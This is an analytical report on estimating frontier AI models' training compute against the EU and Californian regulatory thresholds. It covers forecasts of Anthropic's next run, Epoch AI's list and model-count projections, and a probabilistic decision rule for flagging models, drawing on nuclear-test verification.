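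Extrapolating the general trend gives a result similar to the middle scenario's. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onward, a model released in June 2027 would take 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Starting from Opus 4 gives 4.3 × 10^27. These results shouldn't count as separate evidence, because they agree mainly as a consequence of Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, which imply nearly fivefold annual growth between them. Sonnet is a mid-sized model, while Opus was Anthropic's largest, so comparing them makes growth look faster than it was.

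Relying on trends is risky. GPT-5's estimated training compute was about a twentieth of what fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have given. If Anthropic's next model fell short of the middle scenario by the same factor, training it would use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above California's threshold, but not by much.

The highest estimate in the forecast is about 70 times the lowest, but even the lowest is twice the Californian threshold and 20 times the European one. Post-training would add to these figures. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues proposed, the model would still cross it in every scenario.

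A combination of worse assumptions could bring the run below 10^26. In the low scenario, for example, Anthropic would have to use less than 5% of its chips instead of 10%. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of the run as the start of the "next generation of models". The forecast is more likely to fail because Anthropic cancels the run, or stops it early and starts again with a different design. The prediction should therefore be that the model will almost certainly cross both thresholds if Anthropic completes the run.

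### What to monitor when crossing is nearly certain

The legal questions are then more about dates and releases than about FLOP. Anthropic had planned to start in November, so by then it had presumably settled the size of the run and knew the model would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The European duty to notify can begin before training does, so a notice could be due by mid-December at the latest, weeks before the postponed start.

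Because Anthropic delayed the run and made it depend on a higher standard of alignment and security, it could counter that in November it did not yet know whether the run would go ahead. Outsiders can't see whether the company has notified the Commission, but they can keep a dated copy of Amodei's statement in case the timing is ever disputed.

If pre-training starts on 11 January, it would end on 12 March in the low scenario, 11 April in the middle one and 11 May in the high one. Post-training and testing come after that, so a model released in February would almost certainly be an older one, whatever Anthropic called it. If there is still no news in June, a further delay or a long run would be a more likely explanation than a smaller model.

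Anthropic may reveal more about this run than companies usually do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A second snapshot in the spring could show whether Anthropic had moved more compute to training. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, and Amodei writes that it has begun working with them. These evaluators could confirm whether a run has started without disclosing the model's design. All of this currently depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

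Some of Amodei's proposals for legislation would make monitoring easier by requiring developers to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Even if the assessments were confidential, a regulator would have a dated record of both events.

A finished model that stays inside the company is harder to find out about. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The promise implies that the company may use a model for its own research soon after finishing it, possibly months before releasing it or without ever doing so. Even if Anthropic reports the risks of such use to California, as state law requires, the public may learn of the model only from an interview or a leak.

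A model's training compute may cross both thresholds months before its release, so the lack of a release does not show that the model is below them. A monitor should record separate dates for the start of pre-training, its end, the first internal use and the first release, and leave a date blank when there is no evidence for it.

When Anthropic releases a model, the monitor has to work out which run produced it. If the training-data summary doesn't make this clear, the monitor can at least use the release date to check whether the January run had time to produce the model. A small model distilled from the large one would need its own estimate, as with OpenAI's mini models.

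## Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 and forecasts of how many will follow

Many of the public training-compute estimates for Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude models come from Epoch AI's list of models it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. A regulator can use the total to judge how much work a threshold will create, and a monitor can use the entries to find models worth a closer look. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page still gave a total of 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. Two groups of researchers forecast in spring 2025 how many would follow, but because the list has no newer models, their forecasts have to be checked partly against other evidence.

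### How Epoch AI found the models

Epoch AI looked at recent releases from big developers, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers in its database more briefly.

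Epoch AI used test scores to find large models from lesser-known developers. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models above 10^25: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. The bar was lower on two Chinese leaderboards, where Epoch AI considered any model that outscored ones just under 10^25, such as Yi-Lightning and Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's training compute from published details where possible, and otherwise by benchmark imputation.

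A search by score finds models that perform well, so it could miss a model whose training used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but went badly, unless the developer was one of the seven companies or many people downloaded the model.

Epoch AI compared image and video generators with similar models to judge their scale, and found no image model likely to be above 10^25. Recraft V3 ranked near the top in mid-2025, but its developer probably lacks the resources for a training run that large. The list includes three video generators, which are OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models at this scale and found none.

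### 33 models and 22 doubtful cases

| Grade | Models | With a numerical estimate | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 9 | Parameters and tokens, or chips and training time |
| Low-precision | 14 | 14 | Test scores, cost or partial hardware details |
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | Comparison with other models and the developer's resources |

Epoch AI grades each estimate on the evidence behind it, regardless of how close the estimate is to the threshold. Six of the 25 numerical estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, and three of those six have a high-precision grade.

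Two of the six are from the start-up Inflection. The company reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which meets Epoch AI's criterion of at least 10^25 but may not meet the EU's, which is more than 10^25. For Inflection-2.5, it reported 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and so below the threshold. Epoch AI still entered 10^25, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 and Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much compute. That assumption can fail, since a better model can take less compute to train, as GPT-5 later did.

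Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives margins of error for its wider database. Figures labelled "Confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" ones within 10 and "Speculative" ones within 30. If "high-precision" means the same as "Confident", an entry's estimate must be at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to be safely over the European threshold, and only four of the nine are that high: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-2 and Grok-3. This test is too strict for a model like Nemotron-4 340B, whose published parameter and token counts leave much less room for error.

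Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 but can't confidently rule out. Some have estimates whose range overlaps the threshold. Others had too little information for an estimate, but the model's ranking and the developer's resources suggested it could have crossed the threshold. The 22 include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. The total ranges from nine models, if only high-precision entries are counted, to 55, if every doubtful case is added to the list.

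The total also depends on Epoch AI's policy of counting all variants of a base model as one model. Applying this policy to o1 and o3, which OpenAI presumably built on GPT-4o, would reduce the total from 33 to 31.

The models come from 12 developers, but OpenAI has eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five.

### What the list leaves out

The list can't include models that their developers have never announced. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known, and that most of the missing models are smaller. This assumption is less reliable for a company that uses a new model internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic may do.

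A count can also miss announced models. According to Epoch AI, major models should enter its database within two weeks of release, but the charting tool on its site shows only those with an estimate to plot, such as training compute or parameter count. A very large model may therefore be missing from the chart if its developer publishes no details about it.

The total also differs from the number of models that the EU regulates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that some models are available only outside the EU, such as in China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose AI. Both would make the regulated number smaller, while companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model would make it larger.

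### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast the total amount of AI compute and then divide it among models of different sizes:

1. They assume that compute for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute, 6.3-fold, and a forecast of 3.4-fold to which they give three times the weight.
2. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
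3. They assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute by size, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and draw models at random from each size range until its share is used up.

The pattern in the last step is simple. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, the share of compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is

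A(m) = m^k,

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90% of the compute, the next tenfold band takes 9% and the one below that takes 0.9%. Models in each band are also a tenth as large as those in the band above, so every band contains about the same number of models.

That number depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest model takes a share s of the year's training compute, a typical model in the top band takes about 0.32 × s, and the band contains

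0.9 / (0.32 × s) ≈ 2.8 / s models.

If s is 5%, that is 56 models a year, and if s is 50%, it is five or six. Kumar and Manning's simulations mostly use values of s between these two and give a median of 14 to 16.

A forecast based on 1,000 simulations gives a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148).

With a 40% share for training, the method yields 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. Kumar and Manning also try another group's figure of 90% for that year, which yields 46. The 40% share does look high as a description of actual spending, because Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final runs behind released models.

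The forecast is more sensitive to how compute is spread across model sizes. Setting k between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives smaller models a larger share of compute, raises the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359. Kumar and Manning suggest this range could correct for small models missing from their data.

### Epoch AI's forecast

A month later, Epoch AI published a forecast that starts from the largest training run. Three of its six inputs determine the size of that run: the cost of the computing cluster, its performance per dollar, and the length of the run. The other three are the number of notable models released each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest, and the historical spread of compute across models. A model is "notable" if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically important or the best at something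 when it appears.

The starting values can be checked by hand. At the beginning of 2025, the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. With servers and networking, an H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000, so at $36,000 each the money bought about 83,000 chips. For a 100-day run at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, the hardware formula gives

83,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP,

the same as the estimate for Grok-3 from its reported chip-hours.

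From there, investment grows about threefold a year, performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold, and the length of the training run grows about 13%. Together, these increase training compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI uses for its median. The low and high scenarios change three of the inputs.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
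| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI lowered its investment figures after checking how much electricity the training would take. The median was originally $300 billion and the high scenario $2 trillion. Even after the cut, the high scenario requires about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

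The later counts are probably too low as totals for all models. By 2030, a model of 10^26 FLOP will be average among notable ones, and many others of that size will not be notable. Similarly, by 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. A regulator that planned for 235 models might have to deal with several times as many.

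| Date | Threshold | Kumar and Manning: median and 90% range | Epoch AI: median, with low and high scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 10^25 | 77 (51 to 119) | – |
| End of 2026 | 10^26 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 and 80) |
| End of 2027 | 10^26 | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 |
| End of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 (103 to 306) | – |
| End of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
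| End of 2029 | 10^26 | – | 235 (61 and 528) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well for 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's data on notable models, so the agreement is not independent support. After 2026, Epoch AI's median rises faster. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will grow a little more quickly and that the number of models with compute estimates will grow 18% a year, while Kumar and Manning reduce the share of compute used for training from 2027 onward.

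Both groups also tested their methods against past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those years. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models per threshold, which matters much more for a forecast of ten than for one of 235. The test also extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not test the investment assumptions.

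### The forecasts in late 2026

Epoch AI's list is too old to show how accurate the forecasts were, and none of the short analyses in its *Data Insights* from 18 September to 3 December 2026 gives a new count. A rough check is still possible.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP are probably right. Epoch AI counted about two new models a month crossing that threshold in 2024. If that pace continued after mid-2025, the total was 45 at the end of 2025, equal to Kumar and Manning's median forecast, and will be 69 at the end of 2026, somewhat below their median of 77. At half that pace, the total at the end of 2026 would be 51, the bottom of their range.

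The number of models known to exceed 10^26 is below both median forecasts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above that threshold as of October 2025. That count fits the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's figure of ten looks too high unless several models crossed the threshold unnoticed.

The evidence on individual models now suggests there are five or six base models of this size: GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra, and Grok-3 and Grok 4, which may share a base and count as one. The estimates for Opus 4 and Mythos are weak. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 could add three more. Reaching 12, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, would then take only a few more from other developers or from later Claude models. Reaching their median of 24, or Epoch AI's 30, would take at least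 15 more that nobody has estimated publicly.

Missing estimates could account for part of the gap. In 2023, only 44 of the 70 notable base models had a compute figure, and leading developers have tended to publish fewer details since. If the same proportion were missing now, five or six known models would imply a true total of about eight to ten. Reporting delay matters less for models this large, because a very expensive model counts as notable as soon as it appears, while small models can take years to collect the citations they need. Models that developers have finished but not announced would still be missing.

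The largest known training run is also smaller than Epoch AI expected. A summary on Epoch AI's site, which includes data from July 2026, lists it as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The median projection in the 2025 forecast puts the largest run at around 5 × 10^27 by now. Mythos and Astra may both have passed 10^27, but probably neither came near 5 × 10^27. Kumar and Manning's forecast of two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, with a range from zero to five, fits these estimates better.

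The number of very large models has been closer to Epoch AI's low scenario, even though investment has been high. That scenario assumes that spending levels off after disappointing progress, but spending has kept growing, and Anthropic alone now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. The shortfall in models seems to have arisen because developers put much of the new capacity into experiments, post-training and serving users. Epoch AI had warned that its method assumes a familiar way of training, and that it was unclear how a shift of compute towards answering requests would affect the size of training runs.

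Chip supply also limits how fast the largest runs can grow. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training runs can grow faster than that only if they take a larger share of the world's chips, last longer or use the chips more efficiently. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that producing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require capacity to grow about fivefold each year.

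### Why a fixed line captures more models each year

Kumar and Manning's tenfold bands explain the growth in both forecasts. Suppose developers release 15 models a year in each band. When the largest training run is 10^26 FLOP, one band lies above the European threshold of 10^25, so 15 new models a year exceed it. When the largest run reaches 10^27, two bands lie above the threshold and 30 new models a year exceed it, even if the number of developers and releases stays the same.

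If the largest training run grows 4.1-fold a year, it moves up about 0.6 of a tenfold band annually, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are close to this, implying 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years. The total rises by more each year, but its growth is not exponential, because the annual rate falls from roughly 100% in 2025 to about 40% in 2028.

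A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run rises as that run grows, so it always covers the models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. They expect a threshold at about a third of the largest run to cover 6 to 8 a year, and one at about a thirtieth to cover 20 to 24. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 vary more but show no clear rise, with 7, 19, 16 and then 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

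These figures are for new models per year, while the totals for fixed thresholds are cumulative. If models kept their status permanently, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would add about 60 models between 2025 and 2028, compared with 142 for the fixed threshold of 10^25. The total would stay level only if older models lost that status as the threshold rose.

Epoch AI's list shows the effect of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates reach it. If OpenAI or Anthropic confirmed a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 FLOP, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would still reach it. The other four models would fall below the threshold because of one company's disclosure, even though its competitors made three of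 them.

A threshold tied to the largest models captures a steady number of models each year only while the industry stays about as concentrated as before. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest ranges from 3 to 56, so a regulator using such a threshold could still badly misjudge its workload. Ranking models by compute would set the number more directly. In September 2025, Epoch AI's database labeled a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top 10 by compute when it was released, and a later version uses the top 5. But to apply a rank, a regulator needs good estimates for all the models near the cutoff, and most of their developers do not publish the figures.

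## From an uncertain estimate to a decision to flag a model

An estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP puts a model above the European threshold, but if the estimate could be off threefold, the model is almost as likely to be below it. A monitor must then decide whether to flag the model, which could mean asking the developer about it or publishing a claim. The decision depends on how likely the model is to cross the threshold and on whether a false alarm or a miss would do more harm.

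### Measurement, accounting and pipeline

Measurement uncertainty is doubt about how many operations the developer performed. Accounting uncertainty is doubt about which of those operations count toward the legal threshold. Pipeline uncertainty is doubt about whether and when the developer will release the model. Keeping the three separate helps because different evidence reduces each one.

Even exact compute figures can leave it uncertain whether a model crosses a threshold, because it may be unclear which compute counts. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to train specialist models that it distilled into the final one, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. It is unclear whether the specialists count in Europe, so the legal total is either 8 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25, on either side of the 10^25 threshold. If an outsider's estimates could be off threefold,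 the probability of crossing is 37% if the specialists don't count and 61% if they do. If both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 49%. If the developer then publishes exact figures, the model is certainly below the threshold without the specialists and certainly above it with them, so the overall probability is 50%, almost the same as before.

More precise chip data may not even show how large the disputed part is. Erben and colleagues point out that a record of chip use covers everything that ran on the chip and cannot separate processes that shared it.

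Some accounting disputes are too small to matter. Erben and colleagues discuss a training stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, in which a second copy of the model served as a reference. The whole stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while training Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10^25. A monitor can calculate the total under each reading of the law and ignore the dispute if every result is clearly on the same side of the threshold.

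For the pipeline, the probability that a developer releases a model above the threshold by a given date is

P(release by that date) × P(crossing, if released).

If a monitor thinks a planned model has a 60% chance of coming out by June and a 98% chance of crossing the threshold if it does, the chance of both is about 59%. That figure is useful to a customer who wants to know which models will be on the market. It would be the wrong figure for deciding whether the European duty to notify applies, because that duty can begin before training does.

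### The probability of crossing

Both standard formulas for training compute multiply their inputs, so errors in the inputs multiply too. For example, if an analyst assumes twice the true number of chips and half the true utilisation, the two errors cancel. It therefore makes sense to express the margin of error as a factor k, chosen so that the true figure has a 90% chance of lying between m/k and m × k, where m is the estimate. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 with k = 3, the range is 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25.

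Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the sum of several independent errors tends to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. On the logarithmic scale that distance is ln(k), so the standard deviation is

s = ln(k) / 1.645.

The estimate lies ln(m/T) above the threshold T on the same scale. Dividing by s converts this distance into standard deviations, and the probability of crossing is

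P = Φ(ln(m/T) / s).

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(1.645) is 95%. Any spreadsheet can calculate other values. For m = 2 × 10^25, k = 3 and the European threshold, s is 0.668 and ln(2) is 0.693, so P = Φ(1.04) ≈ 85%.

The table gives the probability of crossing 10^25 for several values of k. The values 3, 10 and 31 correspond to Epoch AI's labels "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative", which denote 90% intervals. A value of 1.3 might suit an estimate based on published parameter and token counts.

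| Estimate | k = 1.3 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Under 1% | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 72% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2 × 10^25 | Over 99% | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × 10^25 | Over 99% | 95% | 78% | 70% |

Weak evidence moves the estimated probability that a model will cross the threshold towards 50%. If the model seems to be under the threshold, weaker evidence therefore raises that probability.

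The same formula appears in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a legal or technical limit. In one of its examples, a drinks container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. A test gives 509.7 kilopascals, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The result is 2.3 standard deviations above the limit, so the container has a 99% chance of meeting the requirement. For training compute, the only difference is that distances are measured on a logarithmic scale.

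American seismologists used multiplicative ranges for a problem much closer to this one. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the seismologists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from distant vibrations. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes their margin as a "factor of uncertainty", which works like k but covers 95% of cases. According to the study, the bell curve is used only for convenience and describes extreme errors badly, and there is no meaningful difference in practice between 95% and 99% confidence. For an estimate of 10^26 with k = 3, the formula gives a 99.97% chance of crossing the European threshold, but a monitor should read that only as "almost certain".

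k is larger than the average error because it has to cover nine cases in ten. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a normal distribution, the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so an average factor of 2.2 corresponds to k ≈ 5. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, k = 5 gives a 68% chance of crossing the European threshold, while using 2.2 as k would give 84%.

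### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, has a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. Read as a 90% range, this implies

k = √(1.0 × 10^26 / 1.1 × 10^25) ≈ 3.0

and s ≈ 0.671. The probabilities are

10^25: Φ(ln(3.4) / 0.671) = Φ(1.82) ≈ 97%

10^26: Φ(ln(0.34) / 0.671) = Φ(−1.61) ≈ 5%.

Epoch AI does not say how much probability its range covers. If it covers only 80%, the model has a 92% chance of crossing the European threshold and an 11% chance of crossing the Californian one. On either reading, the model very probably crosses the European threshold and probably does not cross the Californian one.

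TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* provides more direct evidence about 10^26. It quotes a post relaying a message from Anthropic that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". A monitor can include such a statement using Bayes' theorem, which OIML also uses to combine earlier knowledge with a new measurement. The calculation uses odds, the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing. Before the message, the odds are 5 to 95. Suppose Anthropic would almost certainly say this about a model below 10^26, but would have a one-in-five chance of saying it about a model above, by mistake or because it counted differently. The message then cuts the odds to a fifth, or 1 to 95, which is a probability of about 1%.

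The one-in-five figure is a judgement, and there are three reasons not to make it much smaller. TechCrunch had no confirmation from Anthropic when it published the story. The American reporting rule at 10^26 had lapsed a month before the model's release, so it is unclear which operations Anthropic was counting. Epoch AI based its range on a remark about cost in the same message, so the two pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

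### Combining estimates

If two estimates have independent errors and the same k, their geometric mean is more accurate than either of them. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so two estimates with k = 3 combine into one with

k = 3^(1/√2) ≈ 2.2.

For example, estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 give probabilities of 37% and 85% on their own. Together they give a combined estimate of 1.26 × 10^25 and a probability of 69%.

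A more precise estimate should get more weight, in proportion to 1/s². The combined estimate's 1/s² is then the sum of the separate estimates' 1/s² values. This worked well for estimating the sizes of nuclear tests in Nevada, where the Americans knew the true values. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that three seismic methods had factors of uncertainty of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and that combining them reduced the factor to 1.33, which matches the formula's result.

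For Soviet tests, the study expected combining measurements to reduce the factor only to 1.5 to 1.6, because all the measurements could share an error. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the cold rock under the main Soviet site, so a Soviet test looked larger than an equally powerful American one. Averaging more measurements would not have corrected this. According to *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), failure to allow properly for such differences led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. In 1988 the two countries measured a Soviet test on site. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined two seismic estimates of that test and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site result.

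Compute estimates share errors too. Two hardware-based estimates that both assume 40% utilisation will both be wrong if the true figure was 25%. If the correlation between two estimates' errors is 0.5, combining them reduces k from 3 to 2.6, rather than to the 2.2 expected if the errors were independent. If one estimate follows entirely from the other, as Epoch AI's electricity figure for Grok 4 follows from its chip-hours, k stays at 3. Analysts can use a developer's published figure as they would the on-site measurement, to check a method and correct their estimates for similar models.

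Analysts should correct known errors before they apply the probability formula. V4-Pro's simple estimate is 3% below the European threshold, which gives a 42% chance of crossing when k = 1.3. Adding a plausible figure for attention compute raises that chance to 57%, before counting any post-training.

Disagreement between estimates can also reveal errors. Two independent estimates with k = 3 should be within a factor of 4.7 of each other 90% of the time. If the gap is larger, most likely at least one range is too narrow or one input is wrong. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's own hardware-based and parameter-based figures as evidence of non-compliance. Even with k = 3, chance would produce such a gap only about 1.5% of the time, and a developer knows its inputs much more precisely than k = 3 implies.

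### From single models to a count

A regulator planning its workload needs to know how many models are above the threshold. The expected number is the sum of each model's probability of being above it. For example, four models with probabilities of 15%, 56%, 85% and 95% give an expected count of 2.5. The sum is correct even if the errors in the estimates are correlated.

Correlated errors widen the spread in the number of models above the threshold. If 20 models each have an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 and k = 3, the expected number above the threshold is 11. If the errors are independent, the true number will usually be between 8 and 15. If one mistaken assumption shifts all the estimates by the same factor, either all 20 models are above the threshold or none are.

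The formula gives an expected 21 true crossings with k = 3, and 18 with k = 10, for the 25 numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25. Models estimated to be just below the threshold could make up the difference. If each of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out had a 20% chance of crossing, they would add between four and five expected crossings. The list could therefore contain about the right number of models even if several of them don't belong on it.

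### When to flag

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the monitor flags a model, the expected cost is (1 − P) × F, because the flag is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold. If the monitor does nothing, the expected cost is P × M. Flagging is better when (1 − P) × F is less than P × M, which means when

P > F / (F + M).

The decision depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the monitor does not have to estimate either one separately. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, analyses the same kind of decision for programs that classify cases when some errors are worse than others.

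Weather forecasters use a slightly different version of the rule. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives an example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, so people should take it whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 10%. They pay for the precaution whether or not the weather turns bad. An inquiry into a developer is similar, because it takes staff time even if the suspicion is correct. The two rules agree if M is the harm from a miss minus the cost of the inquiry that would have prevented it.

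For a regulator, a false alarm may mean an unnecessary letter and some work for the developer, while a miss leaves a powerful model without the required safeguards. If the regulator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should send the letter whenever P is above 10%. With k = 3, it would send one for any model estimated above about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the European threshold.

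A journalist who wrongly reports that a model is over the threshold harms the company and loses readers' trust, while waiting may only delay the story by a few weeks. If the journalist considers a false report 19 times as bad as a delay, P has to exceed 95%, so with k = 3 the estimate has to be above 3 × 10^25. Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 68%, would justify a letter from the regulator but not a story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly passes the journalist's test, but fails it if Epoch AI's range is an 80% interval. To report that a company broke the law, the journalist also needs evidence that the law applied to the model and that the company did not comply. Asking the company for comment takes little effort, so it is justified at a much lower probability.

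Metrologists call the gap between the legal limit and the threshold for acting a guard band. For the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, the guard band lay above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would take a measured yield of 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. With a factor of uncertainty of 1.5, a measurement of 185 kilotons implies a probability of about 84% that the test exceeded the limit, enough to justify a diplomatic question but below the journalist's standard.

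A monitor who follows many cases is also more likely to see a large error. By the same study's calculation, if the Soviet Union conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the factor of uncertainty were 2, there would be a 92% chance that at least one measured 225 kilotons or more. Someone who tracks dozens of AI models near a threshold should expect a few convincing false alarms and look for a second kind of evidence before acting on the most striking estimate.

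The rule treats every miss as equally bad, although missing a model at 10^26 FLOP is presumably worse than missing one at 1.1 × 10^25. It can also flag more models than a small office could follow up. With k = 10, the regulator's 10% rule covers every estimate above 1.7 × 10^24. Each extra letter would then take time from a more important case, so a false alarm would do more harm.

OIML's guide recommends stating the decision rule before making the measurement. That makes it harder to adjust the standard to favour a company or produce a good story. The weight given to an error should also reflect its consequences. In the nuclear debate, the US government accepted an uncertainty factor of about 2 in 1974 but later insisted on 1.3. Many people suspected that it chose the new figure because a measuring system it favoured could achieve it.

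### A log entry

A monitor who logs each judgement can update it when new evidence arrives and later check how good the judgements were. Roughly 85% of the models given a probability of about 85% should turn out to be over the threshold. Each entry needs a date, and old entries should stay in the log. The example shows one released model and one planned model as they might appear on 5 December 2026.

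| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's next pre-training run |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Released February 2025 | Planned, to start in January 2027 at the earliest |
| Estimate | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Range | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, read as 90% | 2.1 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^28, from scenarios |
| Evidence | Remark about cost; relayed message about 10^26 | Amodei's essay; chip estimates; spending in securities filings |
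| Accounting doubts | Unknown post-training and synthetic data, which could only raise the total | None large enough to matter |
| Probability of crossing 10^25 | 97% | Over 95%, if Anthropic completes the run |
| Probability of crossing 10^26 | About 1%, down from 5% before the message | Over 95%, if Anthropic completes the run |
| Next event that would change the entry | A compute figure from Anthropic, or a published Commission list | Confirmation that pre-training has begun, or a further delay |
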